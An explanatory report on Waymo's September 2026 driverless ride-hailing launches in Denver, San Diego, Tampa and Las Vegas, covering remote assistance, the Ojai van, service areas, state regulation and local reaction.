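# Waymo's September 2026 expansion to Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas

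## What Waymo operates and how it opens a city

Waymo is Alphabet's self-driving car company. It began in 2009 as a project inside Google and became a separate company in 2016. Customers order a ride through a phone app, as they would with Uber or Lyft, and a robotaxi (a car that carries paying or invited passengers with no human driver) picks them up. In September 2026 Waymo began carrying public riders in four more US cities, starting with Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1 and adding Las Vegas on September 14.

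In this report, "driverless" means that nobody in the car has the job of driving or taking over. Waymo calls this "fully autonomous". A car with a safety driver, an employee who sits ready to take over during testing, is not driverless, even if the software does all the steering. The Waymo Driver is the set of sensors, computer and driving software that Waymo fits to vehicles from other manufacturers. Riders mostly travel in the Jaguar I-PACE, which has the fifth generation of this equipment, or the Ojai, a newer van that has the sixth.

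### From request to drop-off

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes a ride in detail. The commission regulates passenger carriers in that state, so some particulars, such as the minimum age of 18 for account holders, are specific to California.

The rider enters a pickup point and a destination in the app, which warns of a long walk at either end and shows a picture of the vehicle model. When the car arrives, a roof display shows two letters, by default the rider's initials, in a color the rider can choose. The doors unlock from the phone or when the rider comes close. A screen inside has buttons to start the trip, call support, pull over and lock the doors, and it plays a safety video on a first trip. If someone leaves a seat belt undone, the car gives an alert, and a support agent may speak to the passengers through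 the speakers. Cabin cameras let staff check for lost property, broken rules or an emergency.

Riders can change the destination during the trip. Near the end, the software picks a place to stop based on a detailed 3D map, what the sensors detect at the curb, parking law and traffic. A rider who dislikes the spot can press "Pull ahead" to move to the next eligible one. If a cyclist or scooter is approaching as the door opens, the car sounds a warning.

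### Where and when the cars can run

The service area is the mapped zone where Waymo will pick up and drop off riders. The operational design domain is a broader engineering and legal term, which California's regulations define as the specific domain "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate". It covers geography, type of road, speed, weather and time of day.

The domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved for Waymo covers everything from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. If conditions fall outside the domain, the software should bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place.

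San Diego shows how the two terms differ. The department approved a larger territory that included San Diego on November 21, 2025, but Waymo didn't open the service to public riders there until September 2026, and it extended its service area north to La Jolla only in the last week of October. A permit sets an outer limit, and the company chooses how much of it to serve. Waymo also reserves the right, in the January filing, to change the area for some or all of its cars at any time.

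### What remote staff do when a car needs help

A driverless car's software sometimes cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where oddly arranged cones make it unclear which of two lanes is closed. The software sends a question to a human agent, who sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the feeds. The agent may answer the question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software then evaluates the reply and does the driving itself.

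The car also keeps processing the scene while the request is open, and Waymo said in the January filing that the car proceeds on its own in most requests. If it stays stuck, a roadside team retrieves it or Waymo sends a tow truck. Other staff talk to riders, and an Event Response Team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly every 43 cars. That is too few for people to be secretly driving the fleet from a distance, but the ratio doesn't show how often a typical car needs help. Waymo put the median one-way connection delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

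The January filing describes one exception to "advice, not control," a tool that lets Event Response agents move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters story about Waymo's letter to Congress, put the speed at 2 mph. Waymo told Congress that staff had never used the tool outside training.

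Remote staff cannot resolve every situation. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) recounts how a police officer in Austin had to move a stopped Waymo during the response to a shooting. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and then, while in contact with Waymo, nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. By Waymo's count, the whole episode lasted under three minutes, which is still a long delay during a shooting.

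Critics think Waymo understates the human role. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it. Markey's staff also found that half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas and need only a local driver's license. They cited a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent supplied wrong information. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject bad suggestions, but the software did not reject this one.

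Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that a car waiting for remote help could count, for a few tens of seconds, as Level 2 automation, the category in which a human remains responsible for the driving. The argument concerns accountability more than who steers the car. The school bus case gives it some support, because a person's answer contributed to an illegal maneuver. Outsiders can't judge whether such moments are rare or routine because the companies don't disclose how often they occur.

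### The stages of opening a city

Waymo brings the service to a new place in steps, and the word "launch" can refer to several of them.

Waymo first maps the city, recording details such as road type, bus lanes and rail crossings. Its staff study local traffic law and driving habits and update the software accordingly. The cars then drive themselves on local streets with a safety driver aboard, who can take over at any time and is more likely to do so in unusual traffic. Waymo also runs tests in simulation and on closed courses. The company considers its technology "highly transferable" between places, but it still completes a validation process in each new area before it removes the safety driver.

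Waymo then offers driverless trips to its employees only, with the car running as it would for a customer. Reuters reported this step in Miami in 2025, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando due to follow within weeks. Waymo reached the last step in Dallas on August 4, 2026, when it let anyone with the app hail a car there.

Waymo announced the employee stage for the four September cities on July 8, 2026. In *From the road* (2026), it wrote that it was "preparing to launch" driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees riding first and the public "soon". Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo gave no specific date for public rides.

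That post treats the four cities alike, but press reports from the same day put Las Vegas first. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, wrote that driverless rides had started there that day and that the other three cities would follow in the coming weeks, citing CNBC and Waymo's post on X. *Waymo Expanding Robotaxi Service to Four More U.S. Cities* (2026), a CNN Newsource item published by NBC Palm Springs, likewise reported that driverless cars were already on the streets of Las Vegas and that the others were planned soon. Both reports rely on Waymo's statements, so they don't independently confirm the order. Still, they agree on it, and the blog post's use of the future tense for all four cities is compatible with one of them starting that same day. Las Vegas was probably the first of the four to start employee trips, and it was the last to open to the public.

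Waymo opens a city to the public in two stages. Under invited access, people sign up in the app and wait for Waymo to admit them. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reports tens of thousands of sign-ups in each city and says the company will notify those still waiting when their turn comes. Under open access, anyone who downloads the app can request a ride. All four cities opened in September under invited access.

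Waymo moved San Diego and Tampa to open access on October 14, only about six weeks after their first public rides. The announcement did not include Denver, and a week later Waymo was still adding Las Vegas riders gradually. A visitor who read in September that Waymo had "launched" in Las Vegas might well have been unable to hail a car there.

### The Ojai and the sixth-generation Waymo Driver

Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), and Waymo installs its own equipment at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. The van is electric, with a flat floor, a low step and doors that open like an elevator's. Waymo designed it for riders rather than drivers, whereas the I-PACE is a consumer car with sensors added.

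The equipment uses several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras read signs and traffic lights but work less well in darkness, in glare or when dirty. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works at night. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, even in rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens, sometimes before the emergency vehicle is in view.

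The sixth generation does this with fewer parts. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a range of up to 500 meters. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* said the fifth generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the total number of sensors fell by 42%. Electrek also mentioned "fewer radar units", but a 42% cut to 23 sensors implies an earlier total of about 40, which would mean the fifth generation also had six radars. The camera figures are better supported, because Waymo (2026) also said the new system has less than half as many cameras as the old one. Each new camera has a resolution of 17 megapixels, and Waymo says fewer cameras can cover the same surroundings because they are sharper.

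Electrek reported a cost target of under $20,000 per unit for the self-driving hardware, excluding the price of the van. In its two posts about the system, Waymo promises lower costs but gives no figure.

Snow matters for Denver, and Waymo presents the sixth generation as a way into cities with harsh winters. Quartz reported that Waymo trained the software in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. The snow and ice exclusion in the California filing covers both the Ojai and the I-PACE, though it binds Waymo only in California. Serving a snowy city does not necessarily mean driving on snow-covered streets, since a company could keep its cars parked on the worst days.

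At first, only employees could ride in the Ojai. On May 28, 2026, Waymo announced in *Same Driver, new vehicle* that it would offer the first public rides, free of charge, to selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles over the following weeks. On August 19, Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that every rider in those cities could now get one. The commercial fleet then included about 300 of the vans, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). In May, Quartz had put the total fleet at roughly 4,000 vehicles.

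It is harder to establish which of the four new fleets are mostly Ojais. In May, Waymo named Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego, but not Tampa, as the next cities for the van. By September, it was describing the openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa as bringing "our newest vehicle platform and next-generation driver" to more riders. That platform is almost certainly the Ojai, because the only newer vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, had begun tests with a safety driver just two months earlier. On October 6, Waymo announced that a new silver version of the van would begin carrying riders in Las Vegas within weeks.

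Waymo's plans for all four cities therefore include the Ojai, but none of these announcements gives its share of any city's fleet, so it remains unproven that any of the four fleets is mostly Ojai. Press accounts differ on whether Las Vegas was the first. Waymo's September statement suggests that it was not the first of the four to offer the van to the public, since the statement covers three cities that opened two weeks earlier. Only a count by city could show whether it was the first where Ojais made up most of the fleet.

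## The opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa

Waymo began carrying members of the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on Tuesday, September 1, 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. The company announced its "first public riders" in the three cities that day. Business Observer's *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa* (2026) also gives September 1 for Tampa, and KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) gives the same date for San Diego.

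People often misdate the launch to Wednesday, September 2, because some national coverage appeared that day, including Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* for Fox Business. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) added to the confusion in Denver because it originally gave Wednesday as the launch day, then corrected it after hearing from Waymo. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* wrongly put the opening on Monday.

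"Open to the public" meant that riders still needed an invitation. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city, and Waymo admitted them in batches. It didn't say how many would get in at first or when everyone could ride. Axios warned Denver readers not to count on a ride that Tuesday. Electrek reported that Waymo would let people in gradually, though the same article said "anyone can hail a ride".

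Waymo's announcement contains no service areas, fares or fleet sizes. Local reporters supplied those details, mostly from what Waymo told them. The company's word is good evidence on dates, boundaries and who may ride, because it decides these things and any customer with the app can check them. Its word is much weaker evidence on ride volume, waiting times and reliability, because Waymo holds those records and there were no results from public service on launch day. The endorsements in the announcement, including those from a governor, a mayor and advocates for older and blind people, show support for the launch but are not evidence of how long riders wait or how often cars get stuck.

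### Denver

Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and the company first hoped to open "early in 2026", according to Westword. Five months later, it had about a dozen vehicles mapping the city with employees in the driver's seat, but no launch date. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) described Denver as the trickiest of the cities then in testing because of its winter roads. Waymo was also asking local groups, including the Colorado Center for the Blind and AAA Colorado, what they thought of its plans.

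Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026) described the winter as warm and dry. Waymo replied that its cars had driven in snow for years and that data from snowier cities would help the entire fleet. That is a reasonable way to train shared software, but Waymo still opened in Denver with less experience of snow on the city's streets than a normal winter would have provided.

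In July, Waymo began driverless trips for employees in selected Denver neighborhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek (The Colorado Sun, 2026). In August, a reporter for the newspaper took a smooth ride around Washington Park that "felt kind of slow" because the car kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at stop signs. The newspaper found one Denver crash in the past year's federal data. It happened in January, when an employee who had switched off the automated system hit a parked pickup while moving a Waymo closer to the curb in a construction zone, so it is not evidence about the software.

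Denver's public service began with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles, up from the about 50 that Waymo's Chris Bonelli had described to the newspaper two weeks earlier. In *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, Prentzel (2026) reported that the area runs from the University of Denver in the south to the junction of U.S. 36 and Interstate 25 in the north. It reaches Sheridan Boulevard in places on the west side and stops near Central Park on the east. It includes downtown, Capitol Hill, Cherry Creek and the city's main sports venues. Prentzel also reported that Denver riders would travel in the Ojai.

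Denver International Airport was outside Waymo's service area. An airport spokesperson said that talks with Waymo were under way but there was no date, and that Waymo would first need a permit and a commercial registration, as Uber and Lyft do. It is unclear whether Denver riders could take freeway trips at launch.

Waymo said fares would be comparable to those of other ride-hailing services and would vary with demand and time of day. The app shows an estimate before the trip, and Waymo doesn't take tips. The Colorado Sun cited RideWise, a price comparison service, which put the average Waymo ride in 2026 at $19.69. That was 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft, though the newspaper noted that tips could account for the difference. The average predates public service in Denver, so it doesn't measure what Denver riders paid.

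Waymo also sells a $29.99-a-month subscription, Waymo Premier, whose benefits include priority pickups and early access in new cities. Invitations may therefore depend on both when someone signed up and whether they pay for Premier.

Axios cited an August survey by the Colorado Polling Institute in which 58% of voters who had never ridden in a self-driving taxi said they were unlikely to try one, and 32% said they were likely to. Before the launch, some of the cars had trouble with construction on Colfax Avenue, and a chain-reaction crash pushed another vehicle into a stopped Waymo.

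### San Diego

In San Diego, Waymo started by mapping roads. It told Government Technology that it would then send out Zeekr vans in autonomous mode with people behind the wheel. It planned to concentrate on central areas such as downtown, Logan Heights and Pacific Beach, and not to go as far north as La Jolla. Tests with safety drivers began in January 2026, according to Axios San Diego.

In November 2025, Waymo promised to welcome San Diego riders in mid-2026 and posted a map of the area where California's Department of Motor Vehicles had authorized its cars. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo IS Entering San Diego, and More* (2025), some people thought the map's green area showed where the service was already running, opened the app and found no cars.

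On July 8, 2026, Aere (2026) reported that Waymo would soon remove the human from behind the wheel in San Diego. Six weeks later, a writer for Times of San Diego (2026) rode in a Waymo from Balboa Park to Normal Heights and back. The trip was uneventful except for a quick stop when a man abruptly entered a crosswalk. The planned zone was then about 40 square miles, without airport or freeway access "in the early going".

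Waymo's San Diego service opened with about 50 square miles. The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) described the area as stretching from Logan Heights to Pacific Beach and from Sunset Cliffs to Normal Heights. It included most of the city's central neighborhoods, which made it useful for local trips. Visitors flying in would have needed another way to leave the airport. Typical fares and the size of the first fleet remain unclear.

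### Tampa

Waymo mapped Tampa in 2025 with human-driven cars, and in early 2026 it held a training session with first responders from Tampa and Hillsborough County, Axios Tampa Bay reported. In July, Waymo said it would soon begin driverless trips for its employees there.

FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa* put the first service area at nearly 50 square miles, including Hyde Park, Westshore, Water Street and Ybor City. Riders could also reach the Florida Aquarium, Raymond James Stadium and Steinbrenner Field, the Yankees' spring training park. Waymo was also testing across the bay in Pinellas County and hoped to expand into St. Petersburg eventually. Tesla had already started a robotaxi service in Tampa in July.

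Two early riders praised their rides to the station. Paula Sofia Gomez, who leads an association of Hispanic professional women, called hers "really smooth". Scott Young, who chairs the board of a charity for people with low vision, was impressed by how the car changed lanes and what it avoided. Waymo says it works with community groups before a launch, and Young later appeared in one of its announcements, so the two aren't a representative sample of customers.

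Tampa's fares and initial number of cars are unclear, as are San Diego's. Waymo doesn't appear to have served Tampa's airport at launch. In its October announcement for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo mentioned airport rides only in San Antonio, and it promotes airport access so keenly that it would probably have mentioned them in the other two cities. It is also unclear whether Tampa trips could use freeways.

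### What each state requires

Colorado has the lightest published rules for the driving itself. A 2017 law, section 42-4-242 of the state's statutes, lets companies deploy driverless cars as long as they obey traffic law. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning a Requirement That a Commercial Motor Vehicle Have a Human Present*, a 2026 bill, includes the section's text and would make it subject to a new requirement for commercial vehicles. Government Technology's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a Denver Post story from 2025, reported that no state agency independently oversaw the cars and that cities could not ban them or treat them differently from cars with human drivers.

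Waymo seems to need a further approval to charge passengers in Colorado. Axios reported that taxi companies had challenged part of Waymo's "state permitting", arguing that driverless cars compete unfairly and raise safety concerns. It didn't name the permit or give the outcome, so the terms on which Waymo may collect fares remain unclear. It is also not entirely clear where in the state Waymo may operate. Bonelli told The Colorado Sun that state law already allows autonomous vehicles in Colorado, while a State Patrol spokesperson said Waymo had an agreement to operate only in the city of Denver.

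California requires approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which approves the operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorizes the passenger service. The CPUC said in 2023 that companies in its autonomous vehicle programs must keep the relevant DMV permit in good standing, and that applicants for driverless service must submit a plan for protecting passengers. The commission can modify, suspend or revoke its authorization, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explained.

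Waymo received motor vehicle approval for San Diego in November 2025 but still needed the commission's approval (KPBS, 2025). It announced on August 14, 2026 that it had the commission's approval, which covered San Diego and Sacramento (KALW, 2026) and also let Waymo serve more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026). The approval applied to both the Jaguar and the Ojai (Electrek, 2026). Aere (2026) called it the final approval for San Diego, where the first public riders got in 18 days after the announcement. The rules may still change, because the commission has an open proceeding on autonomous passenger service and held a prehearing conference in it on January 9 (CPUC, 2026).

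Alan Clendenin, chairman of the Tampa City Council, told FOX 13 that the state of Florida regulates "everything around rideshare operations", though Waymo would still have to follow local rules of the road (*Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets*). When Waymo opened in Miami in January 2026, Miami Herald (2026) described the service as "not subject to routine regulation by any government agency". These accounts suggest that Florida has no close equivalent of California's passenger service approval, but they don't show what insurance, registration or other conditions a company must meet before it charges for a ride.

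### Local support and resistance

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, welcomed Waymo from the start and linked the September launch to cleaner air. Amy Ford, who directs Denver's transportation department, was also enthusiastic. People who would have to deal with problems had doubts. Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, said in 2025 that if a member asked whom to contact at the state, "I wouldn't know where to send them." Shoshana Lew, the state's transportation director, thought the lack of oversight was appropriate until self-driving cars were established, and expected the Public Utilities Commission and other agencies to oversee them eventually.

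An officer can stop a driverless Waymo, but the State Patrol told The Colorado Sun that it couldn't issue a citation, because Colorado law doesn't count the operating company as a driver. Parking tickets are still possible. Denver's public safety department knew of no moving violations by Waymo. Less than two weeks before public rides began, the city's firefighters still had "upcoming training" on cars that block emergency crews. Colorado Independent Drivers United, a drivers' union, called Waymo a direct threat to jobs.

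On December 4, Doerfler (2026) reported in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* that state lawmakers were looking at how to ticket the cars and what help riders with disabilities may need to board them. The boarding issue complicates Waymo's accessibility case. Blind riders may benefit greatly from having no human driver to refuse a guide dog, as the head of the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind said in Waymo's announcement, but riders who need a person's help to get into the car may lose out.

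Resistance in San Diego was more organized. In January 2026, the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, the regional transit agency, voted to ask the state for local control over whether autonomous vehicles could operate. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera complained to Times of San Diego (2026) that small businesses and working-class drivers "jump through endless hoops" while companies like Waymo get "a 20-day desk review". Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, wanted a public debate before the cars arrived. The San Diego Seniors Community Foundation supported regulation and planning for displaced workers, but called the transit board's vote "deeply disappointing".

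The complaint about speed doesn't fit the dates well. Nine months passed between the motor vehicle approval and the commission's. Waymo filed with the commission in January, so if the August decision was on that filing, the review took about seven months. The complaint about who decides is stronger. The transit board had no control and had to ask the state for it, and it still had none when the service opened.

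Tampa's leaders raised fewer objections. Mayor Jane Castor backed the plan when Waymo first announced it, telling the company that the technology could expand transportation options while reducing crashes and congestion. She supported it again at the launch. Clendenin had tried a Waymo in Los Angeles and found it "very interesting".

### From September to December

San Diego and Tampa moved to open access on October 14. In a post that day, Waymo said it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in those two cities and San Antonio since opening there earlier in the year. This is the closest available figure to ridership for the September launches, but it is of little use for judging them. It combines all three cities, though San Antonio opened months before the other two, and it is unclear whether someone who rode ten times counts once or ten times.

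On October 27, Waymo (2026) announced that it would extend San Diego's service area north to La Jolla over the following week, beyond the limit it had described before testing. The Korea Daily reported that by November 17 the area had grown by about 80%, from 50 to roughly 90 square miles, and also included Clairemont and University City. Tampa was not among the five places in Waymo's October expansion, and there is no clear sign that its original area of nearly 50 square miles has changed.

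Waymo left Denver out of its October 14 announcement and its October 27 expansion, and did not announce open access there in any "From the road" post between September 24 and October 28. The city was therefore probably still under invited access at the end of October. Doerfler's December report described Waymo as expanding in Denver, but that could refer to riders, cars or territory. It is uncertain whether the city has since opened to everyone. Airport service there still had no announced date when the launch coverage appeared.

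It is also unclear how well Waymo's cars will handle Denver's snow. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* put the city's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year, against less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service. Bonelli said the Ojai was designed for such weather, with self-cleaning sensor housings and heaters that prevent ice buildup. Those features address blocked sensors, but a car also has to brake on ice and find its lane when snow covers the markings. Waymo may suspend rides when conditions are too bad. There is no clear evidence yet of how often it has done so in Denver, or whether it has carried public riders there on snow-covered streets.

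## The opening of Las Vegas

Waymo began carrying public riders in Las Vegas on Monday, September 14, 2026, thirteen days after it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters story from that day, called the launch the company's "first foray" into Nevada.

The launch was on Monday, September 14, though some coverage gives the impression that it was on Tuesday. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported it on September 15 without giving the day of the first rides. *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* (Zoltek, 2026) correctly says "Monday", but its time stamp is September 15 in Coordinated Universal Time, when it was about 5:25 p.m. on Monday in Las Vegas.

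Waymo opened its first public service in Nevada on September 14, 2026, in Las Vegas. When it announced its plans on November 3, 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was "returning" to a city it had visited regularly over the years, and promised rides "beginning next summer". The opening met that schedule only if summer is counted as lasting until the September equinox. Employees began taking driverless trips in July, and on August 20 Nevada's regulator approved Waymo's application to sell rides.

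Herger (2026), in *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*, posted footage of a Waymo being tested with a safety driver on September 5, nine days before the public launch. This doesn't contradict the reports of driverless employee trips in July, since Waymo could have been testing some cars with a safety driver while running others without one.

More than 100,000 people had registered interest by the launch, according to Popa, while KSL reported a first fleet of "a few dozen vehicles". Even with 50 cars, there would have been at least 2,000 people on the list for every car. In Houston, Waymo took about six months, from February to August 2026, to carry a little over 100,000 riders from its interest list. But signing up doesn't commit anyone to a ride, and some of the people on the Las Vegas list may live far away and rarely visit.

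### The service area

The first service area covered about 24 square miles along the Strip, the stretch of Las Vegas Boulevard where most of the largest casino resorts stand. According to Popa, it ran from Boulder Junction in the south to Sahara Avenue in the north, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east. Herger reported the same limits on launch day.

In October, Waymo gave the area as 24 square miles, equivalent to a square just under five miles on each side. Zoltek and Popa both wrote "24 miles", which sounds like a length of road.

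That is less than half the size of Denver's first area and about half the size of San Diego's or Tampa's. The small area limits tourists less than residents, because many of the hotels, theaters and convention halls that visitors use are close together along the Strip. Waymo had promised in 2025 to help residents get to work and run errands, but at launch it could do so only for people whose homes and destinations were both near the Strip.

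The name of the Las Vegas service is a little misleading, because the first service area was largely outside the city. Most of the Strip is in unincorporated Clark County, and the city limit crosses it at about Sahara Avenue. In the 2025 announcement, Las Vegas Mayor Shelley Berkley welcomed Waymo as "a proven, safe, new alternative" for residents and visitors.

### Which trips were possible

The Strip runs roughly north to south through the middle of the service area. The Venetian is about halfway up. Allegiant Stadium, where the Las Vegas Raiders play football, is near the southern end, just across Interstate 15. Sahara Avenue crosses the Strip near the northern end. Fremont Street, the center of the older downtown casino district, is about two miles farther north. Harry Reid International Airport is just east of the southern Strip.

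The table shows how these limits apply to a visitor staying at the Venetian and to several residents, assuming Waymo has already admitted each of them from the list.

| Trip | Possible on September 14? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Venetian to Allegiant Stadium | Yes | Both are inside the area |
| The Venetian to Fremont Street | No | Fremont Street is north of Sahara Avenue |
| The Venetian to the Strat, a hotel and observation tower | Probably not | The tower is a short distance north of Sahara Avenue |
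| The Venetian to the airport | No | Waymo started airport rides on October 21 |
| A home in Winchester to a job at a Strip hotel | Yes, if the home is inside the eastern limit | The area reaches Winchester but may not cover all of it |
| A home in Summerlin or Henderson to the Strip | No | Both suburbs are outside the area |
| The Strip to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas | Unclear | The campus is close to the eastern limit |

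Published descriptions give neighborhoods rather than streets for the eastern and western edges of the service area, so a rider near either edge would have to check the map in the app. The northern limit, Sahara Avenue, is much clearer. A visitor going to Fremont Street could have taken a Waymo that far, but would then have needed a bus, a taxi or a long walk.

McCarthy later told travel advisors, in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* (October 22), that the service area "includes major resort corridors and downtown", but the mention of downtown is probably a mistake. McCarthy gave the same 24-square-mile area that Waymo had given the day before, and Waymo had announced no extension north of Sahara Avenue. Advisors who relied on the report could have booked clients into hotels on Fremont Street in the belief that a Waymo would take them there from the airport.

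### Who could ride and what they paid

Waymo opened its Las Vegas service to invited riders. Herger wrote that the cars were "available to the general public", and KSL used similar words, but KSL also reported that Waymo would invite riders and expand the service over time.

An invitation system suits residents better than tourists, because a tourist who signs up on arrival may go home before the invitation comes. Visitors could improve their chances by signing up well before a trip, or possibly by paying for Waymo Premier, which includes early access. It is unclear whether people who already used Waymo in Phoenix or Los Angeles could ride in Las Vegas without a separate invitation.

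Waymo probably charged for rides from the first day, though the evidence is indirect. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced on August 21 that it had authorized Waymo to provide "paid passenger transportation" in Clark County, and required it to submit its rates before offering rides to the public. KSL reported that Amazon's Zoox had until then been the only company selling robotaxi rides in the city, which suggests that Waymo was about to become the second. Herger listed Las Vegas among Waymo's "commercial" services.

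The first riders' trips could still have been free. Waymo was allowed to charge but didn't have to, and it had given free rides when it introduced the Ojai van to the public in three other cities. But it announced those free rides in advance, and the launch reports by KSL, Popa and Herger mention no such offer in Las Vegas. They also give no prices, so the typical fare for a trip along the Strip is unknown.

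It is less clear whether the Las Vegas cars used freeways at first. Interstate 15 runs beside the Strip and lets cars avoid the slow traffic on Las Vegas Boulevard. In an August 4 post, nearly six months after its first public riders in Dallas, Waymo said it was about to begin driverless freeway testing there, which it described as "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". Waymo therefore doesn't need freeways to open a city, and its October post about the Las Vegas airport doesn't mention them. The Las Vegas cars most likely kept to surface streets at first. This would have made some trips slower, but the area was compact enough that riders could still reach every destination in it.

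### What makes the city different

In its 2025 announcement, Waymo called Las Vegas unique but said its "driving dynamics are familiar". However, while people were still driving the cars to map the city, Self Driving Cars 360 quoted a Waymo spokesperson named Trujillo as saying that the company was studying pedestrian numbers and looking for "crazy intersections" that it might not have seen elsewhere. Trujillo expected crowds like those in San Francisco, "especially in areas like the strip".

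These statements are compatible if most of the valley's roads are ordinary and the Strip is the exception. The wide, straight suburban streets resemble those of Phoenix. On the Strip, a driver has to deal with crowds of pedestrians late into the night, some of whom have been drinking or are looking at their phones or the hotels. Driving in San Francisco is useful preparation for dense crowds, but the busiest sidewalks there don't run beside a boulevard as wide as the Strip.

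Waymo also presented the city as badly in need of safer driving. It called Nevada the sixth most dangerous state to drive in and said Las Vegas accounted for 43% of the state's collisions each year. A large city will have a large share of its state's collisions simply because so much of the driving happens there, so comparing the danger in Las Vegas with the rest of Nevada would require the number of miles driven in each.

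Las Vegas is also unusual because so many potential customers are tourists. Waymo said the city had more than 40 million visitors a year and that tourists elsewhere already used its cars both as transport and as an attraction. Visitors often arrive without a car and make short trips between a few well-known places, which suits a small service area. But their numbers vary. Nevada Public Radio's *Zoox robotaxis, airport traffic and Colorado River cuts* (2026) noted in July that the airport was reporting fewer passengers. A few dozen cars could stay busy in a weak year, but a fleet of many hundreds would depend much more on residents or on a recovery in tourism.

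Resort driveways can make pickups difficult. A large casino hotel may occupy a whole block, with its main entrance at the end of a private drive shared by taxis, limousines and valets. Many resorts send app-based cars to a separate pickup point, sometimes inside a garage. If a robotaxi can stop only on a nearby public street, the rider may have to walk a long way through the casino or around the building.

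Waymo can map a driveway, but it needs the owner's cooperation to get a reserved space there. In May 2025, Resorts World Las Vegas (2025) gave Zoox a "dedicated and branded" place to pick up and drop off riders, and called the deal the first official agreement between a robotaxi company and a Las Vegas resort. A competitor with better software but no such agreement could offer a worse trip because its riders would have to walk farther.

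Summer afternoons in Las Vegas regularly pass 100°F, which makes an electric van use more of its battery for cooling and makes waiting outdoors unpleasant. Waymo had better evidence about how the Ojai would handle this heat than about how it would handle snow in Denver, because Phoenix is at least as hot and Waymo was already offering public rides in the Ojai there during the summer of 2026. Still, the Las Vegas service opened after the hottest weeks of the year, so the public won't have used it through a full summer until 2027.

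### The stadium and the Venetian

Waymo announced its agreement with the Raiders and Allegiant Stadium on August 13, a week before the state approved the company's application and a month before the public could ride. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo partners with Las Vegas Raiders for autonomous ride-hailing service* called it a multiyear deal. The Raiders said it was the first between a professional football club and an autonomous vehicle company.

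The deal's main benefit for riders is a dedicated Waymo pickup and drop-off area at the stadium, marked with signs. In its August post, Waymo said the area would serve games, concerts and other major events. The deal also includes promotions that give one Waymo rider at each Raiders home game a VIP upgrade and let local children step onto the field through a "Kickoff Kid" program.

A reserved area solves the problem of where to stop, but not the shortage of vans. The Ojai carries four passengers, so 50 full vans could take 200 people at once. Allegiant Stadium holds about 65,000 for football. Even if every van made four trips after a game, which is optimistic in stadium traffic, the fleet would carry 800 people, or a little over 1% of a full crowd. The rest of the city would meanwhile have no Waymos. At its launch size, the service could be convenient for a small number of invited fans but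 wouldn't noticeably reduce traffic after a game.

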